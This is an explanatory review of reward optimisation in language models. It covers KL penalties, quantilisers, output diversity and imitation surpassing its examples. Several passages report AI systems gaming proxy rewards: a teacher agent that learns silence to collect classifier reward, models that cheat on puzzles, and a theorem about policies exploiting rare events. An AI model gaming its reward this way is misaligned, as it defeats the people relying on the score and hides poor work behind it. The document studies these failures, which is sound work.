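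More training data helps only because more of the simple events will already have occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that short programs can specify enormous numbers. The event "the number of steps has reached ten to the power of ten billion" takes only a few words to describe, but no training set will ever include it. They also give the more practical example of self-driving car developers, who keep encountering new road conditions despite huge datasets.

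The failure that Kwa and colleagues describe disappears when the reward has an upper limit, but the one that Cohen and colleagues describe occurs even though the utility never exceeds 1. Using a different measure of distance does not necessarily help either. Cohen and colleagues show that with total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the base model imitates people perfectly.

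### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. It was the base model for an agent that played a teacher, and it also wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation.

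An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the agent had found a rewarding strategy, or so strong that the agent learned nothing. The agent was therefore built so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation couldn't exceed a budget of 10 or 20.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, a conversation could fit many of them, and the rewards added up to a high total. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue, so further silence used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent moved in the same direction with only moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred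 the original model's teaching to the budget-20 agent's in 88.7% of cases, and to the budget-10 agent's in 84.7%.

A budget of 10 is enough to make a pattern permanent if the base model would produce it once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers the student with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from the people in the training data than from the model that imitates them. A low average per token gives little reassurance either. A budget of 20 over 256 tokens averages less than 0.08 per token. Longer conversations with the same total budget had an even lower average, but empty turns were at least as frequent.

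The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can, with little penalty, steer a real imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. The theorem's more worrying step, in which the behaviour is simple because it maximises the reward, remains undemonstrated, and the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event.

The theorem's imitator is very different from a neural network because it uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues argue that a problem for such a careful reasoner should worry anyone building more careful learning systems, and they cite the view that neural networks also favour short programs. But nobody has shown that a trained network assigns probability to the twins in the proof. The theorem also proves only that a harmful policy with a low KL exists. To find it, training would need an agent that can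 recognise the event and plan well enough to exploit it. Finally, the theorem counts the penalty for changing behaviour once over a whole lifetime, while a chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh. A penalty applied to each conversation would count the change every time.

### An imitator that asks for help

The twins are a problem because the imitator averages over every explanation it can't rule out. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the minimum probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

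Suppose three explanations of how people act remain plausible, and they give actions A, B and C probabilities of 60/40/0, 58/40/2 and 50/45/5 percent. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, 50/40/0, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people would, so any policy within a certain KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to people. In this example, a policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can't take action C, because the imitator gives it zero probability.

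The set must be large enough to include the truth with high probability, but a larger set also leads to more disagreement and more requests. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the probability of asking have a finite sum over all time. Requests must therefore become rare, but the probability could still fall as 1/√t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

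This imitator is also impossible to compute exactly, and nobody has a practical version. One possible approximation is to train several networks and take the lowest probability among them. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might overlook the same explanation.

### Quantilisers

An older proposal limits the search directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the *quantiliser*, which ranks actions from a trusted distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that maximises stock market profits regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser with q = 1% would choose at random among the best 1% of the strategies used by, say, human traders.

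Picking from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as in the trusted distribution. For any harm that is never negative, this gives

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution) / q

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or how the proxy gets it wrong. If a trusted trader chooses a strategy that causes a crash one time in a million, the quantiliser chooses it at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000. A limit on KL is much weaker. This quantiliser has a KL of log 100, or 4.6, from the trusted distribution, and another policy with the same KL could choose the one-in-a-million strategy 38% of the time. KL is an average over actions, so a policy can stay within the limit while making one rare action far more likely, whereas the quantiliser limits the increase for each action separately.

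A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes this as a choice about how much risk to accept, and notes that quantilisers are still only a theoretical proposal. But for single outputs, keeping the best of N samples has the same kind of guarantee, with N in place of 1/q. The guarantee weakens when a task involves many separate choices. If harm requires a particular sequence of ten actions, and the system quantilises each one with q = 10%, the sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Ranking whole sequences avoids this, but requires generating and scoring many complete attempts.

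Cohen and colleagues identified the trusted distribution as the weak point. In practice it would be an imitator, so the guarantee limits faults to a multiple of the imitator's rate, not people's. If the imitator gives C 1% of the time and the proxy ranks C first, a quantiliser with q = 1% gives C every time. In the puzzle experiment, 1.2% of the references the models learned from were cheats. If a base model cheated at that rate, a quantiliser with q = 10% could cheat at most 12% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning reached 96%.

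## What each method does to the diversity of outputs

In the three-answer example, a policy that always answers A no longer gives B, a good answer that 40% of people give. A model can lose variety in one respect and keep it in another, so whether researchers find such losses in real models depends partly on how they measure variety.

The most direct measure of diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it answers the same prompt many times. Another is how much its answers differ across prompts. The story model that put "galactic" in nearly every story had lost variety across prompts, even if its stories for any one prompt still differed. A model that always gives the same story for a given prompt has no variety on that prompt, but its stories for different prompts could still be quite different.

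Pass@k reflects variety only where it affects correctness. Sixteen different wrong answers score no better than the same wrong answer repeated sixteen times. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, so its average pass@1 is 30% and its average pass@16 is 99.7%. If training leaves it solving four of the problems 95% of the time and the other six never, pass@1 rises to 38% but pass@16 falls to 40%.

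### Three methods on one summarisation task

In the first careful comparison, which dates from 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained two early open models, LLaMA and OPT, to summarise Reddit posts (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2024). They compared imitation, best-of-n sampling from the imitation-trained model, and reinforcement learning on a reward model with a KL penalty.

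Kirk and colleagues had each model generate 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They measured variety on one prompt by comparing the 16 summaries of the same post and averaging over the posts, and variety across prompts by comparing one summary from each post. They scored variety in wording by the number of distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length. To score variety in meaning, they turned each summary into a vector and subtracted the average similarity between vectors from one, so identical summaries score zero. The table gives the results for an OPT model with 2.7 billion parameters. They did not tabulate single-prompt variety for best-of-n.

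| Measure | Imitation | Best of 64 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, wording | 0.80 | – | 0.16 |
| One prompt, meaning | 0.45 | – | 0.13 |
| Across prompts, wording | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Across prompts, meaning | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the variety among outputs for a single prompt but very little of the variety across prompts. In the largest OPT model (6.7 billion parameters), single-prompt diversity scores fell from 0.79 to 0.07 for wording and from 0.45 to 0.06 for meaning, so the 16 summaries of a post had an average similarity in meaning of 0.94. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradict or imply each other, also fell sharply for OPT but showed no meaningful difference for LLaMA.

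Across prompts, only the smallest OPT model lost much variety of wording, from 0.86 to 0.69. With LLaMA, reinforcement learning caused a small loss, while best-of-16 sampling produced about as much variety of wording and meaning as imitation, or more. Reinforcement learning and best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the loss.

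GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the reinforcement-trained LLaMA's more uniform summaries of Reddit posts to the imitation-trained model's. It also preferred them on news articles, which neither model had trained on. Best-of-16 did better still, but it has to generate 16 summaries for every one it returns. On general requests instead of summaries, the researchers found no meaningful differences in variety, though they suspect that their measures don't work well on longer answers.

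When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 1, quality generally fell, and so did the variety of outputs for a single prompt, even though a larger penalty should keep the policy closer to the imitation-trained model.

### What perfect training would produce

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that much of the loss follows from the objective itself, so a better optimiser would not prevent it. ("Mode collapse" here means that a policy concentrates on one group of good answers and drops the others.) An earlier version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), gives the derivation. Under the best policy for a KL-penalised reward, the ratio between two answers to the same prompt is:

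π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

Two outputs with equal scores therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a base model solves a problem by a standard method half the time and by an elegant one once in a thousand attempts. If a checker gives both solutions one point, training can make both more common at the expense of wrong answers, but the standard method remains 500 times as common as the elegant one.

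The exponential magnifies even slight differences in score. In the three-answer example, lowering B's score from 0.70 to 0.65 at β = 0.02 multiplies the ratio of A to B by e^2.5, or about 12. A then gets about 95% of the probability that A and B share, instead of 60%. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that developers often use β = 0.001, at which a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally common before training. Learned reward models rarely give two answers identical scores, so a difference too small for any reader to notice can eliminate one of them.

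To become as likely as a common answer, a rare one must score higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. For the elegant solution, this is 0.12 at β = 0.02 and 0.62 at β = 0.1. In a simulation with two good answers, the rarer one scored 1.0 and the more common one 0.75, and the base model gave the more common one about 6.7 times the probability. The formula predicts that the best policy switches from preferring the common answer to preferring the rare one as β falls below 0.132. The trained policy did prefer the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10.

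The formula doesn't explain everything that happens in training. A stronger penalty moves the best policy back towards the base model, so it should have restored variety in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, but variety fell. Results also differed from the formula's prediction in GX-Chen and colleagues' own language experiment. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose randomly between 1 and 2 and rewarded both answers equally. The best policy would have kept the base model's mix of answers. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, however, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, and most runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred.

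### Paying more for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives rare good answers exactly the extra reward they need. The developer sets a score above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers in a batch, the program finds the one that the base model considers most probable, called the anchor z, and changes the reward of every good answer y to

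r(z) + β log[π₀(z) / π₀(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original scores. With this reward, the best policy gives every good answer the same probability. In the three-answer example with β = 0.02, A is the anchor and B's reward becomes 0.708, just enough to make B as probable as A.

The method relies on the scorer to identify good answers. If the threshold is 0.7, the bad answer C also passes, and each answer gets a third of the probability. C's share is then lower than the 99% it would get from ordinary training, but far higher than the 1% it had in the base model. If the threshold is 0.8, only C passes and nothing improves. Among answers that pass, the extra reward also cancels the KL penalty's tendency to favor natural text, so a strange string that wrongly gets a high score becomes as likely as a good answer.

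In the random-number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still followed the required format. A test on open-ended questions gave mixed results. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, with RLOO (a similar algorithm that compares each answer with the others in its group), and with MARA added to RLOO. In the table, the quality score comes from a reward model not used in training, and the last column counts distinct kinds of answer.

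| Training | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

Every method made the wording more varied and the meanings less varied, and MARA did not increase the variety of meaning. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a likely gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed that number, whereas the diversity of the OPT summaries collapsed. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method on each of two tasks.

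Sinha and colleagues attribute the problem to how training proceeds. They argue that, without a KL penalty, a common answer gains probability faster than an equally good rare one. This could explain the random-number runs that lost one of two equally rewarded answers. Their example is a grid on which 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward at both. GRPO found both goals early in training but later stopped reaching the one with fewer paths. In language, an answer that people can phrase in many ways would have a similar advantage.

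The correction divides each reward by the probability of its outcome, estimated from how often that outcome appears in the group. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give A, 4 give B, and all 16 are correct. Under ordinary GRPO, this group provides no learning signal. With the correction, each A gets a reward of 1.33 and each B gets 4, so the update makes B more likely and A less likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on problems with a known, finite set of valid answers, such as listing the cause-and-effect diagrams that fit some observations. They measured the share of valid answers that each trained model eventually produced.

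| Task | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules | 10% | 61% |

The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so we can't tell how many of the missing valid answers were lost through GRPO and how many the model never gave. The correction's effect also depended on its settings. In the diagram task, the share fell from 44% with groups of 16 to 26% with groups of 32, with all else equal.

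The drug-discovery results are harder to interpret because Sinha and colleagues' baseline may have been unusually weak. On one task, the standard method found one molecule scoring above 0.80, and the corrected method found 1,478. But when GX-Chen and colleagues used the same standard method, with a reward adapted from the same source, it found its first 100 such molecules after about 1,400 evaluations. In Sinha and colleagues' test, it hadn't found 100 after 5,000.

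To apply the correction to essays and stories, a developer would first have to decide which texts count as the same answer. Without that decision, sixteen essays almost always count as sixteen different answers, so each has a frequency of 1/16 and the correction multiplies every reward by 16. GRPO's normalisation then removes this factor, and the update is the same as it would be without the correction.

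### Forward or reverse KL

Most KL penalties use reverse KL. Minimising reverse KL fits a single bell curve to one of two clusters, while minimising forward KL spreads the curve over both. Several researchers therefore blame reverse KL for the loss of variety in outputs.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on mathematics problems and database queries with a reverse KL penalty, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. Their pass@k also fell. The paper's alternative method first identifies the prompts that the base model nearly always answers correctly. It stores one of the base model's correct answers to each and applies forward KL to that answer. On all other prompts, the model trains on reward alone. With Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this method improved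 both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO. In the paper's tests, models trained with forward KL also produced several styles of solution, while those trained with reverse KL produced only one.

Applying forward KL to a stored answer amounts to imitation, which Li and colleagues describe as rehearsal. A single stored answer contains only one way to solve a problem, so some of the improvement in pass@k may come from the model remembering how to solve old problems rather than from more varied solutions. The method changes both the direction of the KL and which prompts the penalty applies to, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

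GX-Chen and colleagues reject the explanation based on bell curves. A bell curve has to choose between clusters because it can't fit both, but a large network can represent many clusters at once. With such a flexible model, minimising KL in either direction can reproduce the whole target. What matters then is the target, which depends on the rewards, the base model and β. They also derive the best policy under a forward KL penalty:

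π(y) = β π₀(y) / [Λ − r(y)]

Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded answers keep their base ratio here too, but a small score gap has a considerably different effect under the two penalties. The table shows how much probability B keeps when A and B are the only answers, with base probabilities of 60% and 40% and scores of 0.70 and 0.65.

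| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 13% |
| 0.005 | 0.003% | 4% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | 0.8% |

As GX-Chen and colleagues say, both policies concentrate on A as the penalty weakens. But B's share falls exponentially with 1/β under reverse KL and only in proportion to β under forward KL, so forward KL better preserves slightly lower-rated answers, along with bad ones. If B were wrong, scoring 0 to A's 1, it would still keep a 0.8% share under forward KL at β = 0.02, while reverse KL would virtually eliminate it.

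*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL, but here the divergence is measured against the distribution that the rewards define. The paper argues that methods that minimise this divergence tend to cover only part of that distribution. Forward KL would need samples from the distribution, which nobody can draw directly, so the paper instead matches probabilities by squared error.

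A 2026 result favours reverse KL for mathematics, at least when training applies it properly. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, note that GRPO charges each token only for its own departure from the base model. An early token also determines what the model writes later. If an unusual opening leads to many unusual sentences, the opening should bear part of that cost. They therefore give token i the weight

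A − β Σ log(π / π₀), summed over token i and all later tokens

where A is the usual GRPO advantage. If three tokens have log ratios of 0.1, 1.2 and 0.9, the charge for the first token is based on 2.2 instead of 0.1. In the main test with a large model, this raised pass@16 in mathematics compared with the usual penalties, and the policy kept more randomness while moving less far from the base model.

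This result conflicts with Li and colleagues' less than it seems to, because the two studies used different baselines. Shah and colleagues showed that GRPO's usual penalty, though meant to be reverse KL, pulls the policy back as forward KL does. Yao and colleagues therefore improved on a penalty that already behaved partly like forward KL, whereas Li and colleagues improved on training without rehearsal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, observe that the direction of the KL is often entangled with other choices, such as how to estimate it from an older policy's samples. A fair test would change only the direction and tune β separately for each, because the same value has such different effects.

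### Imitation can narrow a model too

Imitation reproduces the variety in its references only if the model learns their distribution, but a training set usually contains one reference per prompt. Suppose it has 100 similar prompts, 60 with A as the reference and 40 with B. A model that can't yet distinguish the prompts minimises its loss by giving A a 60% probability and B 40% on every prompt. After many passes over the data, it can lower its loss further by memorising which answer belongs to which prompt. It then almost always answers A on the first 60 prompts and B on the other 40. The answers across all the prompts are as varied as before, but repeated answers to any one prompt are nearly identical.

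On a new prompt, such a model may concentrate its probability just as strongly on one answer, and if that answer is wrong, drawing more samples won't help. Dang, Baek and colleagues described this pattern in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). As they fine-tuned models on worked solutions, pass@1 kept improving while pass@k got worse. Averaging the weights from late in training with those from early in training recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1.

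Averaging may help because it makes success more even across problems, and uneven success lowers pass@k, as in the ten-problem example. The early model is less certain of its answers, so averaging its weights with the late model's can restore some chance of success on problems that the late model always gets wrong. Raising the sampling temperature also makes a model less certain, but Dang and colleagues found that it could not match the gain from averaging. A developer who plans to follow imitation with reinforcement learning has another reason to stop early or average the weights, because reinforcement learning can't reward a correct answer that never appears among the samples.

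### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper, tested many language models on open-ended requests of the kind that real users send. Each model tended to repeat itself, and different models gave strikingly similar answers to the same request. This suggests that users who get repetitive answers from one model often won't get more variety by switching to another.

Measures of a single model's variety can't detect similarity between models. If two models each divided their poems evenly between the same two metaphors, both would look moderately varied, but switching between them would give the user nothing new. The similarity could come from overlapping training text, from developers using one model's outputs as another's references, or from reward models that favour the same style. The paper's finding doesn't by itself distinguish between these causes. The paper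 also reports that reward models and language-model judges match human ratings less well on answers about which people disagree. Training on such scores could then favour the answer that scores higher over another that many people like just as much.

### When losing answers is an improvement

Some variety consists of mistakes. When reinforcement learning on a sound reward removes C from the three-answer example, the policy becomes less varied without losing anything of value. Kirk and colleagues' scores count every summary, including the imitation-trained model's bad ones, so the fall from 0.79 to 0.07 overstates the loss of good summaries by an unknown amount. Sinha and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own method can preserve undesirable answers if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

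Counting only acceptable answers distinguishes a model that has lost only bad answers from one that has also lost good ones. Suppose a base model gives each of five good answers 10% of the time and bad answers the other 50%. One trained model gives each good answer 20% of the time, and another always gives the same good answer. Both have a perfect pass@1 and pass@k, and both are less varied than the base model, but only the second has lost any good answers. The share of valid answers that a model can produce, which Sinha and colleagues measured, would be 100% for the first and 20% for the second. To measure this for stories, someone would have to judge which stories are good and which really differ from each other.

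How much the loss of diversity matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a single reliable summary may be better off with a model that always writes nearly the same one. Kirk and colleagues name three uses that need variety: writing stories, searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, and generating many candidates to select from. Variety also matters when many people use the same model. If thirty students in a class ask it for an essay, each may get a good one, but the essays will be nearly the same.

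Image models provide some evidence that training can discard good outputs along with bad ones. *ReNFT* (2026) starts with an image model that has a high reward but has collapsed badly. After reward training, the images a model generates without a prompt show the style that the training favoured. The method uses this style, together with images from the frozen base model, to build pairs of images for the same prompt. It then trains the model towards the higher-scoring image in each pair and away from the other.

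The repair raised an automatic measure of variety by 59% for a model trained on PickScore and by 55% for one trained on GenEval, and both models kept about 99% of their reward. If the collapse had removed only low-scoring pictures, restoring this much variety should have lowered the reward more. But the collapsed models had learned to exploit these same rewards, so only people could confirm that the recovered pictures are good.

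## Can a model become better than its examples?

In the three-answer example, imitation did no better than the average of its references, while a proxy reward could lead to answers better or worse than any that people write. Early evidence that language models can reach the better answers came from summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used about 123,000 posts, each with a summary by its writer. They trained models to imitate these reference summaries, improved the models by reinforcement learning on a reward model, and asked people to compare the models' summaries with the references.

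A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons after both stages, while a model ten times as large won 43% after imitation alone. Reward training led to longer summaries, which people tended to prefer, and this explains about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held equal, people still preferred the reward-trained model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. 45% of its summaries got the top score for overall quality on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from imitation alone.

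Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, by best-of-n sampling from the imitation-trained model with n up to 2,048. Human preference for the results peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE matched human preferences on about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from an imitation-trained model. When both came from the reward-trained model, ROUGE fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the larger reward model still matched human preferences 62% of the time. A score that measures similarity to a reference is of little use for ranking summaries that are mostly better than the reference.

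The references were fairly easy to beat, since Reddit users had written them for their own posts. The reward models depended on thousands of hours of paid judging. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend as much on better examples, so their comparison doesn't show what imitation would have achieved with the same budget.

A second dataset, of news articles, shows how much the references matter. Its reference summaries are the highlights that news sites print beside their articles. People rated them 5.54 out of 7, while the first three sentences of each article scored 6.23, or 5.68 after a correction for length. Of the 20 reference summaries that scored at least three points below the opening sentences, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. T5, a model trained to imitate the highlights, scored 5.92 with summaries of the same average length.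 It may have done better than the highlights because it copied much more of its wording from the articles and so had less opportunity to add unsupported claims.

### Answering questions with a browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web with text commands. Paid workers answered questions in the same browser, producing about 6,000 demonstrations for the model to imitate. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train a reward model. The demonstrators knew the criteria people would use to judge the answers, so they were stronger competition for the model than Reddit users summarising their own posts.

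The best system was trained to imitate the demonstrations, then generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-64 sampling). People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time and to answers from imitation alone 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same reward model beat imitation alone only 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling brought little further benefit.

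Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for best-of-n's advantage. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites and choose an answer after seeing what each search found. Reinforcement learning may also have been more likely to exploit errors in the reward model, which had learned mostly from the answers of imitation-trained and best-of-n systems.

The win rates also allow a rough estimate of how the other methods would do against the demonstrators. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the system that could choose among many attempts leads the demonstrators by 0.24 points (a 56% win rate) and imitation alone by 0.75 (68%). Imitation alone would therefore be 0.51 points behind the demonstrators and win about 37% of comparisons with them, and reinforcement learning would win about 45%. On this estimate, only the system that could choose among many attempts did better than its examples.

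Much of the original gap between imitation and reinforcement learning disappeared when Nakano and colleagues tuned the imitation baseline's sampling temperature and number of passes over the demonstrations. The best system did better than people only on familiar kinds of question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which is below human performance.

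### When imitation outplays its teachers

Nakano and colleagues didn't expect a model to beat its demonstrators through imitation alone, except perhaps by making fewer random mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. They use "transcendence" for a model that imitates a group of experts and earns a higher average reward than the best of them.

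Suppose each expert is equally likely to have supplied the example for any input. A perfect imitator then gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities, so its average reward is the average of theirs. This can't exceed the best expert's average reward, so sampling at T = 1 cannot produce transcendence. At a temperature close to zero, however, the model always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to letting the experts vote.

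Suppose three chess players face many positions, each with one good move and one bad one. Each player always makes the same move in a given position. If each finds the good move in 70% of positions, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.7³, or 34%, of positions. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44%. The majority is therefore right in 78% of positions. The table compares this case with three others.

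| Players' accuracy | Mistakes | Best player | Imitation at T = 1 | Imitation near T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | Independent | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | In the same positions | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | Independent | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | Independent | 90% | 70% | 79% |

The vote removes mistakes only if the players make them in different positions and are right more often than not. In the last row, the vote does better than the average player but not better than the best one. A single player can be enough if the mistakes are random. If one player picks the good move with 70% probability in every position, the good move is always the most probable, and a model that imitates this player near T = 0 never makes a mistake.

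To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on human games from the chess website Lichess. The models learned from the moves as text, without the rules or a view of the board. One model learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, another from games up to 1300 and a third from games up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not exceed its 1500 limit.

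Lowering the temperature of the first model from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By the engine's estimate, the model's chance of winning after a move rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious mistake that others of the same strength would have avoided in that position.

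Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. In common positions, moves in the games by players rated up to 1500 were less varied than those in the other two sets. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a stronger player who makes random errors. Averaging can't remove errors that all the players share. But the first two models ended at about the same rating despite their different data, so part of the limit may come from the size of the network or from playing without a view of the board.

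Low temperatures also improved short answers in a reading test, but they can cause repetition in long open-ended text, as greedy decoding did with GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors differs from finding solutions that no expert could devise.

A model trained by imitation can also surpass the experts it learned from at T = 1 if they mostly answer questions in their own fields. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, and each writes 90% of the answers in their own field. On an equal mix of questions, each expert alone scores 50%, but a perfect imitator scores 90% because it reproduces the mix of answers in each field, 90% of which are right. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill selection" and distinguishes it from "skill denoising", the removal of errors in the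 chess example. It also describes "skill generalization", in which a model goes beyond what any single expert can do. In the paper's experiments, simulated experts know different parts of a network of facts, and several kinds of diversity in the data help the model surpass these experts.

### Copying a stronger model

Developers often have one strong teacher instead of many imperfect ones. In 2023, many hoped that a small open model could catch up with ChatGPT by imitating its answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

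The results were different on tests of knowledge. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31. The models in the last column learned from about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated to resemble the test.

| Model | Before imitation | After imitating conversations | After imitating similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
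| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The models learned ChatGPT's style from the conversations. Before this training, LLaMA used a list in only 13% of cases where ChatGPT did. After training on the full set, it did so in 81%, almost the same as the 83% agreement between two separate answers from ChatGPT. Almost all the answers also took on an authoritative tone. One imitation model compared two reinforcement learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT's answer, but its comparison was completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge or much time could easily miss such errors.

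Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from the first stage of training, which uses about a thousand times as much text as imitation does. A larger base model improved the results much more than additional conversations did. Imitation can teach the student to guess when the teacher knows a fact that the student doesn't. The student learns to answer certain kinds of questions confidently, with a name and a date, but a few thousand examples can't supply the names and dates for all the other questions.

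Imitation worked better when the examples were close to the task, and later reasoning models used this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a student version trained to imitate long worked solutions from DeepSeek R1. The student solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. It already knew a good deal of mathematics, and worked solutions show how to reach an answer as well as what a good answer looks like. The 2023 result is therefore better evidence against copying a teacher's general conversation than against imitation itself. But a student that only copies one teacher is still limited to roughly that teacher's ability, apart from any errors that a low temperature removes.

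### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues mainly asked whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them in mathematics. The pattern was similar for programming and for problems with images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

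The change also appeared within a single run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

A model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, and is more likely to do so at least once over many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model produced a sound solution to 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

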